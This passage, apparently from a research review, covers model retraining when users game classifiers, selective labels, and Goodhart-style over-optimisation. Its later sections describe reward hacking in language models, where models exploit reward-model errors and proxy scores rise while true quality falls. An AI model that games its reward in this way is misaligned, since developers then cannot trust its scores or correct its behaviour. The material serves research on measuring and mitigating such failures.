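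Couto and colleagues tested speed in a market that meets this condition, with 85% good borrowers and a profit of 20 on each repaid loan. When lenders and borrowers adapt at the same speed, 30% of starting points end in unpunished faking. When lenders adapt five times faster, 52% do. By these payoffs, lenders earn an average of 9.5 per applicant when faking goes unpunished, compared with 17 when they are all strict. Adapting faster therefore makes the less profitable outcome more likely. Borrowers are better off when faking goes unpunished, because the good ones no longer overpay and the bad ones get loans.

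The equations suggest why. At about 84% of starting points, a moderate lender initially earns more than a strict one, largely because strict lenders reject good borrowers who haven't overqualified. But good borrowers keep moving towards overqualifying until fewer than 10% of lenders are strict. If lenders adapt slowly, most good borrowers have overqualified before the market turns moderate, and strict lending then earns more. If lenders adapt quickly, they can turn moderate before that happens. Good borrowers then stop overqualifying, and a lender that went back to being strict would lose them.

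This is indirect evidence about retraining, because the lenders never fit a model to data, and $r$ measures how quickly they copy the more profitable of two policies. Speed affects how many starting points lead to each end point, but not which end points are possible. Couto and colleagues spaced the starting points evenly over all mixes of strategies, so the 52% isn't the probability that a real market would go wrong. If fewer than about 71% of borrowers were good, unpunished faking wouldn't last at any speed.

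### When faster retraining helps both sides

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) are more favourable to speed in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*. They argue that whichever side updates more slowly effectively moves first. If an email provider leaves a spam filter in place for months, spammers will tailor their messages to that filter. If the provider retrains every few hours and spammers change tactics once a week, sensible spammers will largely ignore the current filter and send whichever messages will lead the provider to retrain it most in their favour.

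One of their examples uses linear regression. Everyone wants a high prediction and can shift their features by up to some limit without changing the true outcome. Suppose the limit is 2 and the correct weight on honest data is 1. If the decision-maker is slow, people shift by the full 2. The decision-maker does best by anticipating this and setting the weight at 0.2, which adds 0.4 to its loss, and people raise their predictions by $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$.

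A fast decision-maker responds to a shift of $m$ by lowering the weight to $1/(1+m^2)$, so people gain $m/(1+m^2)$. This gain is highest at $m = 1$, so people who foresee the retraining stop there. The weight is then 0.5, the added loss is 0.25 and people gain 0.5, so both sides do better than before. If the limit is 1 or less, the two orders of play give the same result.

A weakness of this example is that its regression has no constant term. A constant term would let the decision-maker cancel the uniform shift, and speed would no longer affect its accuracy. A second example avoids this problem because only people with a negative label shift their features. Zrnic and colleagues prove that in this second example neither side does worse when the decision-maker is fast, and in some of their simulations both do better.

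Couto and colleagues suggest that their results differ because they model many competing lenders, whereas Zrnic and colleagues model one decision-maker. The models also differ in foresight, since borrowers in the replicator model copy what works best now and never hold back to avoid a stricter rule later. Zrnic and colleagues also keep the true labels fixed, which rules out improvement. Their simulations let the faster side update 100 or 200 times for each update by the slower side.

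Zrnic and colleagues' model also treats everyone's behaviour as a single aggregate choice. One spammer who holds back has almost no effect on the filter, so restraint helps spammers only if they act together. People sometimes do coordinate like this. The paper cites fieldwork on ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to trigger surge pricing and then logged back on. But a developer couldn't normally count on such coordination. Zrnic and colleagues also warn that if both sides can choose their speed and both prefer to lead, each may wait for the other.

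### Memory and exploration

A developer can change which data it retrains on rather than how quickly it retrains. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) studies users who can't change their features but can choose which service to use, such as loan applicants who go to whichever digital lender will accept them. Each lender has data only on the applicants who choose it.

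In Shekhtman and Dean's smallest example, two lenders each wrongly accept one bad applicant. Each lender retrains on its latest data and learns to reject that applicant, who moves to the other lender. At the next retraining, each lender's latest data no longer includes the applicant it rejected, so it accepts them again, and the two applicants swap places forever. If the lenders also give any weight to past data, they stop making errors after a finite number of rounds and the bad applicants leave. In simulations with five services, this took four rounds on banknote data and seven on bank-account fraud data, from which Shekhtman and Dean had removed the cases their classifier couldn't separate.

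The guarantee holds only if some available classifier makes no errors and people's features never change. Under those conditions, whatever a lender has learned remains true. When people game the system, old data describe how they behaved under old rules. Retraining on all past data can still help, as it did for Björkegren and colleagues, but it no longer leads to zero error.

A developer that remembers past data still can't learn from it about responses it has never tried. Banihashem, Collina and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, where users and an AI system have the same aims, so nobody is trying to cheat. In their setting, users adapt strategically, their prompts only partly reveal what they want, and the developer retrains greedily, choosing whatever looks best on existing data without trying alternatives to learn from them.

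Suppose a chatbot answers every request immediately, so users learn to write long, detailed prompts. Clarifying questions would add nothing to these prompts, so retraining doesn't teach the chatbot to ask them. Both sides might do better with short prompts followed by a question, but neither gains by changing alone. Banihashem and colleagues prove that greedy retraining can stall at a poor outcome of this general kind with positive probability in every version of their model. In some versions it ends up strictly worse than where it began, and not only in a few finely balanced cases. The model is stylised and doesn't show how often either failure happens in practice, but it does show that retraining can fail even when there is no conflict of interest.

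### Retraining and stable signals

The most optimistic account of retraining comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Hardt, a co-author of *Strategic Classification*, considers outcomes that the model helps to cause. A video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the ones with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. Suppose that when the platform deploys predictions $f$, the average watch time is

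$$a f^* + b f.$$

Here $f^*$ is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as a video's quality. Its strength is $a$, and $b$ is the strength of the model's own influence. The platform refits the model by minimising squared error plus a penalty of $\delta$ times the squared prediction. A penalty like this is a form of regularisation, which developers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. The next predictions are

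$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a f^* + b f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

Each round multiplies the distance to the settling point by $b/(1+\delta)$. Retraining therefore converges from any starting point when $|b| < 1+\delta$, and it settles at

$$\frac{a}{1+\delta-b}\,f^*.$$

The platform can always meet the condition by raising $\delta$. The settled predictions are then proportional to the stable signal, so they rank the videos by quality even if $a$ is very small.

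Hardt describes a platform where display ranking accounts for 90% of a click and quality for 10%. Suppose $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$ to match, and the first model ranks two videos in the wrong order, predicting 4 for one with a quality of 8 and 8 for one with a quality of 4. Without any penalty, the seventh retraining puts them in the right order, and the predictions then approach 8 and 4. If $b$ is 3 instead, the error grows every round. With $b$ still at 3 and a penalty of $\delta = 6$, the predictions are in the right order after five rounds and settle at 0.2 and 0.1. These are a seventh of the actual watch times, because the penalty shrinks predictions as well as feedback.

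Hardt shows that the platform can recover the missing scale by comparing three consecutive models, as long as $a$ and $b$ stay constant. A platform that needs only a ranking can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. This works for any positive $b$, but it is slower when $b$ is larger relative to $a$.

The same argument applies to language models trained on a mixture of fresh human text and text from earlier models. If 10% of the data in each round is fresh and the developer discards old data, the gap between the model and the human text shrinks by 10% a round. If the developer keeps all the data, the gap eventually shrinks in proportion to $t^{-0.1}$ after $t$ rounds, so each halving multiplies the total number of rounds needed by about a thousand. Keeping old data reduces overcorrection, as in the lending simulations, but it slows recovery when a model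 reinforces its own mistakes.

Hardt's results also cover influence that varies between items or over time, with weaker conclusions. Suppose $a = 0.1$ and one video has a quality of 8 and $b = 0.2$. Another has a quality of 6 but gains more from prominent display, with $b = 0.6$. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 1.0 and 1.5, so the lower-quality video ranks higher. By Hardt's formula, any penalty above 0.8 corrects the order. If conditions keep changing, there may be no single stable point. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models this for credit scoring by mixing strategic borrowers with people who ignore the model but whose features change over time. Its bound on instability includes a term for how much the second group's features change.

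### Regularisation when people game

Under Hardt's theorem, deployment may freely change how often each kind of case appears, as long as no kind disappears or appears for the first time. But what a given set of features predicts may change only through the model's direct influence on the outcome. Gaming usually violates this second condition by changing what a given score predicts, so the theorem doesn't cover the loan examples.

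A penalty can still help. In the previous section's worked example, $\beta$ is the weight on a feature that people can inflate, and $k$ measures how much gaming distorts it. The figures below extend that example by applying Hardt's penalty to the part of the prediction that depends on the feature, which changes the update to

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{(1+\delta)(1+k\beta^2)}.$$

| Penalty $\delta$ | Loss, $k = 1$ | Loss, $k = 9$ |
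|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.318 | Alternates, average 3.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.289 | Alternates, average 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.302 | 0.556 |
| 1 | 0.364 | 0.569 |
| 3 | 0.586 | 0.669 |
| Commitment optimum | 0.289 | 0.556 |

With $k = 9$, a penalty of 0.5 ends the cycle and slowly brings retraining to the commitment optimum. With $k = 1$, a penalty of about 0.25 reaches the optimum, and a penalty of 1 is worse than none. When $k$ is above 9, the penalty that would bring retraining to the optimum is too weak to stop the cycle, so the developer has to accept a somewhat worse rule or dampen the updates another way.

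Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, find the same dependence in a different model. A developer predicts a single number $\theta$, and deploying it changes both the mean and the spread of the data. Each unit of $\theta$ raises the mean by $\mu$, which is below 1, and the standard deviation by $\sigma$. Plain retraining then settles at a point whose loss exceeds the optimum's by a fraction

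$$\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-\mu)^2}.$$

Here, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ measure how strongly the model's prediction shifts the mean and the spread of the data. If the model moves only the mean, $\sigma$ is zero and retraining finds the optimum. If $\sigma$ and $\mu$ are both 0.5, retraining leads to twice the optimal loss, because the lowest loss comes from a slightly inaccurate prediction that keeps the data less spread out.

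Kabra and Patel prove that the right penalty removes this gap. Its formula contains $\sigma$, $\mu$ and the mean and spread that the data would have if $\theta$ were zero, and they acknowledge that a developer would need good estimates of these quantities to use it in practice. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025), by contrast, recommends regularisation because it works without a precise description of how people respond. The table is consistent with both views. With $k = 9$, every penalty in it beats plain retraining, so a developer who knows only that gaming is severe can safely add one. The developer needs better information to get close to the optimum, or to know whether to add a penalty at all when gaming is mild.

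Kabra and Patel's example also shows that recovering a ranking is not always enough. The example has only one prediction, so there is nothing to rank and only the prediction's level matters. A lender that makes a fixed number of loans can manage with a correct ranking of applicants, but one that sets interest rates needs to know how likely each applicant is to repay.

Sampling error also keeps a model from fully settling if the developer refits it on the same number of new cases each round, because every sample is slightly different. This happens even when the model moves only the mean. Kabra and Patel show that collecting more data each round fixes this, as does a penalty on moving away from the previous model that grows over time. Unlike a penalty on large predictions, this penalty makes the approach steadier without changing where the model settles.

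### What the stable signal measures

Even where Hardt's theorem applies, retraining recovers the part of the measured outcome that does not depend on the model. That part matches the intended objective only if the measure is sound. This is an inference from the formula, not one of Hardt's results.

Suppose the platform wants to promote informative videos, and two videos have informative values of 8 and 4. If the second is also sensational enough to add 6 to its appeal, the stable signal in watch time is 8 for the first video and 10 for the second. Retraining will settle on ranking the second video higher, even if the initial model ranked the two correctly. A larger penalty doesn't correct the ranking, because it shrinks both predictions in the same proportion.

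Some gaming would also become part of the stable signal. If a video's producer buys fake views no matter what the current model rewards, retraining can't distinguish those views from quality. The platform would need a different measure, such as a check on whether the viewers are real.

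## Retraining on labels the system helped to produce

In most of the models so far, the developer eventually learns the correct label for every case, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. In practice, the labels often depend on the system's own decisions. A developer may save money by letting the current model label new cases, and a lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. Ratings of a chatbot likewise cover only the answers it gave. A developer can therefore predict users' responses perfectly and still retrain on misleading data.

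### When the model labels its own training data

Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, analyse a loop in which people label some of the training data and the model labels the rest. In their example of a college that admits students every year, each round has four steps:

1. Applicants look at the previous year's model and change their features if admission is worth the cost.
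2. The current model labels $N$ of these applicants as qualified or unqualified, and the college treats its labels as true.
3. Human experts label a much smaller number, $K$, drawn from the student population as it was before anyone adapted.
4. The college adds both batches to its earlier data and fits the next model.

Every change that applicants make in this model is a real improvement. Someone who raises a feature becomes as likely to be qualified as anyone else with the same value, so gaming doesn't cause the problem.

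Xie and Zhang illustrate the problem with ten people. The college starts with four correctly labelled students, two of them qualified. Four new applicants then improve enough to pass the model's threshold. The model labels all four as qualified because they passed, but only three are. Experts label two more students, one of them qualified. The training data now contain seven positive labels, although only six of the ten people are qualified. The next model learns from these inflated labels and accepts more applicants, which inflates the following batch of labels further.

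Xie and Zhang prove that the expected acceptance rate rises every round. If $K/N$ is below some threshold, the rate approaches 100%. The threshold depends on the population, and they have no formula for it.

The share of applicants who are truly qualified rises when applicants first respond, because responding improves them, but it can then fall as the model becomes more lenient. Xie and Zhang prove that the share never rises again after this first response if, among the people the first model would reject, there are more people closer to the cut-off and an extra point adds more to a person's chance of being qualified there. Under these conditions, as the cut-off drops, fewer people are just below it, and those who climb over it improve less. The share never falls below its level before anyone responded, so the college can lose only the improvement that its first model encouraged.

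Under these conditions, the gap between the acceptance rate and the qualified share keeps growing if the experts are unbiased or too generous. If the experts are too harsh, the model's growing leniency at first offsets their bias, so the gap shrinks, though it may later widen again.

Xie and Zhang ran their main experiments for 15 rounds, averaged over 100 runs, starting from a population in which half were qualified. In each round, the model labelled 2,000 applicants and experts labelled 100. The experts over- or underestimated people's chances by 0.1 in the synthetic data and by 0.06 in a simulated population based on the German Credit dataset. In both cases acceptance rose throughout and the qualified share fell after the first response, although neither population met the conditions of the theorem. The same trends appeared with 600 expert labels per round. Without expert labels, acceptance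 came close to 100% after tens of rounds. When experts labelled everything, the gap between acceptance and the qualified share stayed roughly constant and reflected only the experts' bias. The applicants' responses came from a formula in every experiment, so the results are evidence about the retraining loop, not about how real applicants behave.

The proof that acceptance always rises treats the first model's acceptance rate as equal to the average chance that an applicant is qualified. Both are one half in the synthetic data, but a cut-off can make them very different. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022), which studies the same kind of loop without strategic users, gives an example. Suppose a set of photographs of female health workers contains twice as many nurses as doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. The most accurate label for each picture is "nurse",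 so the model labels them all as nurses and the next training set exaggerates the imbalance. Similarly, if most applicants to a college had a 30% chance of being qualified, the model would label nearly all of them unqualified. Acceptance could then drift downwards unless enough applicants adapted.

Xie and Zhang's correction, taken from Taori and Hashimoto, is to assign labels at random according to the model's probabilities. An applicant with a 75% chance of being qualified gets a positive label three times out of four. In the ten-person example, this gives the correct number of positive labels, six, on average. Xie and Zhang prove that if the model's probabilities fit its training data, random labelling preserves the relationship between features and labels in the experts' data. This stops the drift but also keeps any bias in the experts' labels.

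The correction also relies on applicants' changes being real improvements. Suppose someone with a 50% chance of being qualified games their features to look like someone with a 75% chance. Random labelling will give them a positive label 75% of the time. The experts' labels wouldn't reveal the error, because the experts see only people who haven't changed their features.

### Labels that exist only for accepted cases

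A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes the same difficulty in testing algorithms that screen résumés, since a firm has no interview results for candidates it didn't interview.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures the size of the problem with unusually good data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those the company accepted normally. A lender that judged all its applicants by its existing customers would greatly underestimate how many would fall behind.

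Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated a lender that repeatedly accepted applicants, observed who repaid and retrained its model. When tested on accepted cases, the model appeared to have a bad-loan rate of 1.4% among the applicants it ranked safest, but the true rate among new applicants was 21%. A model trained with everyone's labels would have had a rate about six percentage points lower. The lender's model still improved slowly as data accumulated, so in this simulation selective labels made the model look better than it was and slowed its learning, but did not make it steadily worse.

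Retraining can also move a model in the wrong direction. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example in which nobody adapts and every applicant would repay. One applicant in ten has a feature of $+1$, and the others have $-1$. The model's score is $\theta$ times the feature, where $\theta$ can range from 0 to a limit $B$, and the lender accepts scores of zero or more. With everyone's labels, retraining would choose $\theta = 0$ and accept all applicants. But if the lender starts with any positive $\theta$, it accepts only the $+1$ group. All of them repay, so retraining pushes $\theta$ up to $B$, and the lender keeps rejecting the other 90% of applicants, who would also have repaid.

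This example is artificial, since a model with a constant term could learn that everyone repays. It proves that selective labels alone can make retraining go as wrong as the range of possible models allows, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Planning for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose using real labels for accepted applicants and cautious assumptions for the rest. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ on the chance of repayment. The expected loss is linear in that chance, so it is highest at one of the two limits. The lender then retrains the model using a smooth upper bound on this worst-case loss.

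If retraining with full labels would meet Perdomo and colleagues' condition for convergence, $\rho < 1$, the method eventually stays within a distance of about

$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\rho}$$

from the stable point. Here $\kappa$ is the largest error that the missing labels can cause in one round. For logistic regression, $\kappa$ is at most proportional to the average of $u-l$ over all applicants, with accepted applicants counted as zero. The guarantee is therefore weak when the lender rejects many people and knows little about them. It also doesn't ensure that the model stops changing, and the stable point may itself be far from the commitment optimum.

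The lender can narrow the limits by comparing each rejected applicant with similar people it has accepted. This requires a figure for how quickly the chance of repayment can change as applicants become less similar. The lender can't get that figure from accepted cases alone, because two populations can be identical above the cut-off and differ below it.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants based on US credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds. The average width of the limits fell to about 0.08, and the method's loss was close to that of retraining with every label. Retraining only on accepted applicants ended further from the stable point, and adding accepted cases from earlier rounds barely helped because mostly the same kinds of people were missing each time. The researchers gave the method the correct figure for how quickly repayment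 chances change. Errors of up to 50% in that figure barely changed the loss, although setting it too low invalidates the guarantee.

### An illustration of hidden decline

This example uses invented numbers to show how selective labels can hide the effects of gaming. A lender sorts 800 honest applicants a year into four equal bands, A to D, in which 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% would repay. Another 40 applicants never repay. They can fake their way into any band and choose the lowest one the lender still accepts, because it is the easiest to fake. A repaid loan earns $28 and a default costs $72, so the lender drops any band in which fewer than 72% repay.

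In the first year the fraudsters join band D, where repayment falls to 160 out of 240, or 67%. The lender retrains and drops the band. The fraudsters move to band C, where repayment falls to 71%, and the lender drops that too. They then move to band B, where 75% still repay, and the rule stops changing.

| Year | Bands accepted | Loans | Repaid | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
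| 1 | A, B, C, D | 840 | 700 | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | A, B, C | 640 | 540 | 84% | 69% |
| 3 | A, B | 440 | 370 | 84% | 52% |

Measured accuracy is the share of loans that borrowers repaid. True accuracy also covers the people the lender rejected, and counts a rejection as correct only if the person would have defaulted. By the third year the lender is rejecting 330 people who would have repaid, and it has no data on them. Its profit has fallen from $9,520 to $5,320, even though each update removed a band that was losing money at the time.

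### What fresh labels can repair, and what they cost

Labels from people limit how far a model can amplify its own errors. Suppose that each round adds $m$ human labels and $k$ model labels, and that one round of training shifts some statistic, such as the share of positive predictions, by at most $\delta$ from its value in the training data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total shift then never exceeds

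$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta,$$

provided that $\delta$ doesn't grow as the dataset does. If 20% of new labels are human, the limit is five times the one-round error. If 50% are human, it is twice the error.

How much the extra labels help depends on $\delta$. In an image-classification test with a small $\delta$, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds with 20% human labels, and by 0.3 points with 50%. The model's accuracy improved in both cases even though the bias grew. In another test, on images of activities where 70% of the people were women, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, it did so 97% of the time with 20% human labels and 95% with 50%. The larger human share made little difference because the model exaggerated the pattern so strongly each time it trained.

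Selective labels need a different remedy, because an expert can only predict whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A lender can instead accept some applicants at random and see whether they repay. In Valdrighi and colleagues' simulation, 2,000 random acceptances gave a cautious estimate of how quickly repayment chances change, nearly twice the true value. Using this estimate raised the loss only from 0.336 to 0.337, though the model ended up further from the stable point.

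Accepting applicants at random can be expensive. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375, interest of 17.33% and a loss of half the amount owed on a default. On these terms, a repaid loan earns about $65 and a default loses about $155. If 66% of borrowers default, the average random loan loses about $80, and 1,967 such loans lose about $158,000. This estimate is rough because the loan terms come from the US market and would make even Monedo's ordinary loans unprofitable. It also leaves out the harm to borrowers who take on debts they can't repay.

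Cheaper options recover less of the lost performance. Kozodoi and colleagues' best method of guessing labels for rejected applicants recovered about a quarter of it in their simulation. Guessed labels were more useful for evaluating a model than for training it. On the Monedo data, they cut the typical error in estimating the bad-loan rate from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) suggests using differences between decision-makers, because one might have accepted an applicant whom another rejected. This produces labels without extra risky loans, but it can't help with applicants whom everyone rejects.

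Random acceptance also measures only how people behave under the current rule. In the invented example, suppose the lender accepted a few random applicants from band D after dropping it. The fraudsters would have little reason to return for a small chance of a loan, so about 80% of these borrowers would repay. If the lender then reopened the band, the fraudsters would come back and repayment would fall back to 67%. Even with the fraudsters, the lender would earn most by keeping all four bands open, but it could discover this only by comparing its total profit under each rule.

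## Over-optimisation of an imperfect measure

Over-optimisation can make a measure fail even when everyone is honest and the labels are sound. It happens when a developer pushes a proxy past the point where further gains in it reduce the intended objective. In the examples so far, measures failed because people reacted to them or because labels were missing or wrong. Most research on over-optimisation leaves out strategic users, so it provides a baseline for judging how much worse gaming makes the problem.

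### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four kinds of failure:

- Regressional failure comes from noise in the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.
- Extremal failure occurs when the measure reaches values where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so it underestimates the most damaging storms.
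- Causal failure occurs when the person using the measure changes what it depends on. A company that builds many windmills in a windy place can slow the wind there, and the speeds it planned around are then wrong.
- Adversarial failure requires someone with different aims. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat with some caution, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

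User gaming is adversarial and usually resembles the cobra story. The lender's rule makes a high score valuable, so applicants look for something that raises it and that nobody previously had a reason to change. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe people who already have their own aims and exploit a selection they know is coming. A group that rates a chatbot's answers strategically to influence the next version would fit this description.

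The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that the original law doesn't seem to have been about regressional failure. The first objection partly applies to user gaming, because adversaries work through the other three mechanisms (regressional, extremal and causal). An applicant can add noise to a score, push it into a range where it means something different, or set it directly, so it helps to know how each mechanism works without an adversary.

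### Why selecting on a noisy measure also selects noise

Suppose the measure $M$ is the goal $G$ plus independent noise $X$, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. The best forecast of $G$ from $M$ comes from the same regression as in the earlier worked example on gaming, with noise in place of the gaming term:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,m.$$

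If the two variances are equal, half of any lead in the measure is real and half is luck. The second and third columns of the table show what happens when a developer picks the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates and both variances are 1.

| Candidates | Winner's score, normal noise | Winner's true quality, normal noise | Winner's true quality (0 to 10), rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
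| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 5.0 |

With normal noise, stronger selection makes the winner's score overstate its quality by more and more, but quality keeps rising, so the developer is disappointed without having over-optimised. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest of the four failures to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. The developer multiplies the score by the fraction above to get an unbiased forecast, and still picks the candidate with the highest score.

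### Heavy-tailed error

The last column uses a different kind of error. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the measure is exact for 999 candidates in 1,000. For the remaining one, a fault adds a random amount of up to a million points. With ten candidates, probably none has a fault, and the developer picks a very good one. With 10,000, about ten have faults, and the developer picks the one with the largest fault. That candidate is, on average, no better than one chosen at random, so selection no longer helps.

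These invented faults represent heavy-tailed error, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution. When error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, an extremely high score almost always comes from one very large error rather than from high quality and moderate luck.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse several cases in which the goal is spread evenly over a fixed range. When the measure's error is exponential, stricter selection eventually stops helping but does no harm, which they call a weak Goodhart effect. When the error follows a power law, which has a much thicker tail, stricter selection first raises quality and then lowers it to the average of the unselected population, which is the strong effect. As a rough guide for thick-tailed error, they suggest that selecting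 more strictly than the top half can be counterproductive even if the measure's correlation with the goal is 0.9. Selecting the top 1% safely would need a correlation of about 0.99995.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result without assuming a fixed range. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average quality returns to the unselected population's average as the required score rises. If error is still independent but has a thin enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. A developer therefore needs to know how large the rarest errors are, but can learn very little about them from a correlation measured on ordinary cases.

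### Over-optimising a reward model

With language models, researchers could measure over-optimisation directly. A reward model is trained to predict human ratings, and developers use its output as the reward when training another model. They can score millions of answers this way without asking people about each one, but the reward model is a proxy with its own errors.

The standard early experiment comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so the OpenAI researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these choices, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked how the gold score changed.

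They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it earns more proxy reward. To measure how far either method had moved the language model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the new one, then

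$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

For best-of-$n$ this is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it grows slowly even when $n$ is large. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it, with different values for each method. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The proxy reward keeps rising, so a developer who could see only the proxy would not notice the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$.

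Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed where the gold score peaked. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance and worked much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

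### Why the gold reward falls

Independent normal noise can't explain the fall in quality, since quality never declines under such noise alone. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

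Heavy-tailed error is another possible explanation, and it would make limits on KL divergence unreliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a new model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the original stays close to zero. It can do this by giving an answer with a reward above some huge number $t$ about once in every $t$ attempts. These rare answers raise the average reward considerably but hardly change the model's overall behaviour, so true quality can stay at its original level.

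However, when Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They suspect that Gao and colleagues' result comes from a dependence between error and quality instead. One of their examples shows that failure doesn't require heavy tails. In it, quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the measure is exact except when quality is between −1 and 1, where it has normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But very high scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, so the candidates that pass very strict selection have an average quality no higher than 1.

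### What later work has found

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, over-optimisation persists across all these approaches.

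Over-optimisation has also turned up in new applications. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in models that control robots, choosing from more candidate actions increasingly favoured those whose scores were too high. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that training on whole conversations did not make a reward model harder to exploit than training on single replies. The language model exploited the same patterns in both settings.

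*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four ways true reward can change as a proxy is optimised. It can improve steadily, decline immediately, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model was trained on a reward for surface features of its answers, and this proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that even a middling reward for a bad answer can stall training near that answer, although other reward errors are harmless or even useful.

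Developers usually control over-optimisation by limiting how far the language model may move, so they need to know where to set the limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the amount of preference data. If the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the KL limit is $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

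$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed, and the best of $2M$ such draws improves very slowly as $M$ grows. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the formula's dependence on $M$ explained at least 97% of the variation in peak true reward. When noise changed about a third of the labels, it explained about 95%.

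$K$ should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising $K$ by about 2.3, which for best-of-$n$ means choosing from about ten times as many answers. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human ratings or with a language model whose weights change during training.

Some remedies allow stronger optimisation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the score of answers unlike those the reward model usually receives, and in its tests best-of-$n$ then kept improving as $n$ grew. In the robot study, choosing at random with a bias towards high scores, instead of always taking the highest, helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion.

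### Whether retraining the reward model resets the problem

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier language model wrote. Optimisation leads the new language model to write kinds of answers that are rare in the reward model's training data. The obvious remedy is to collect ratings on the new answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again.

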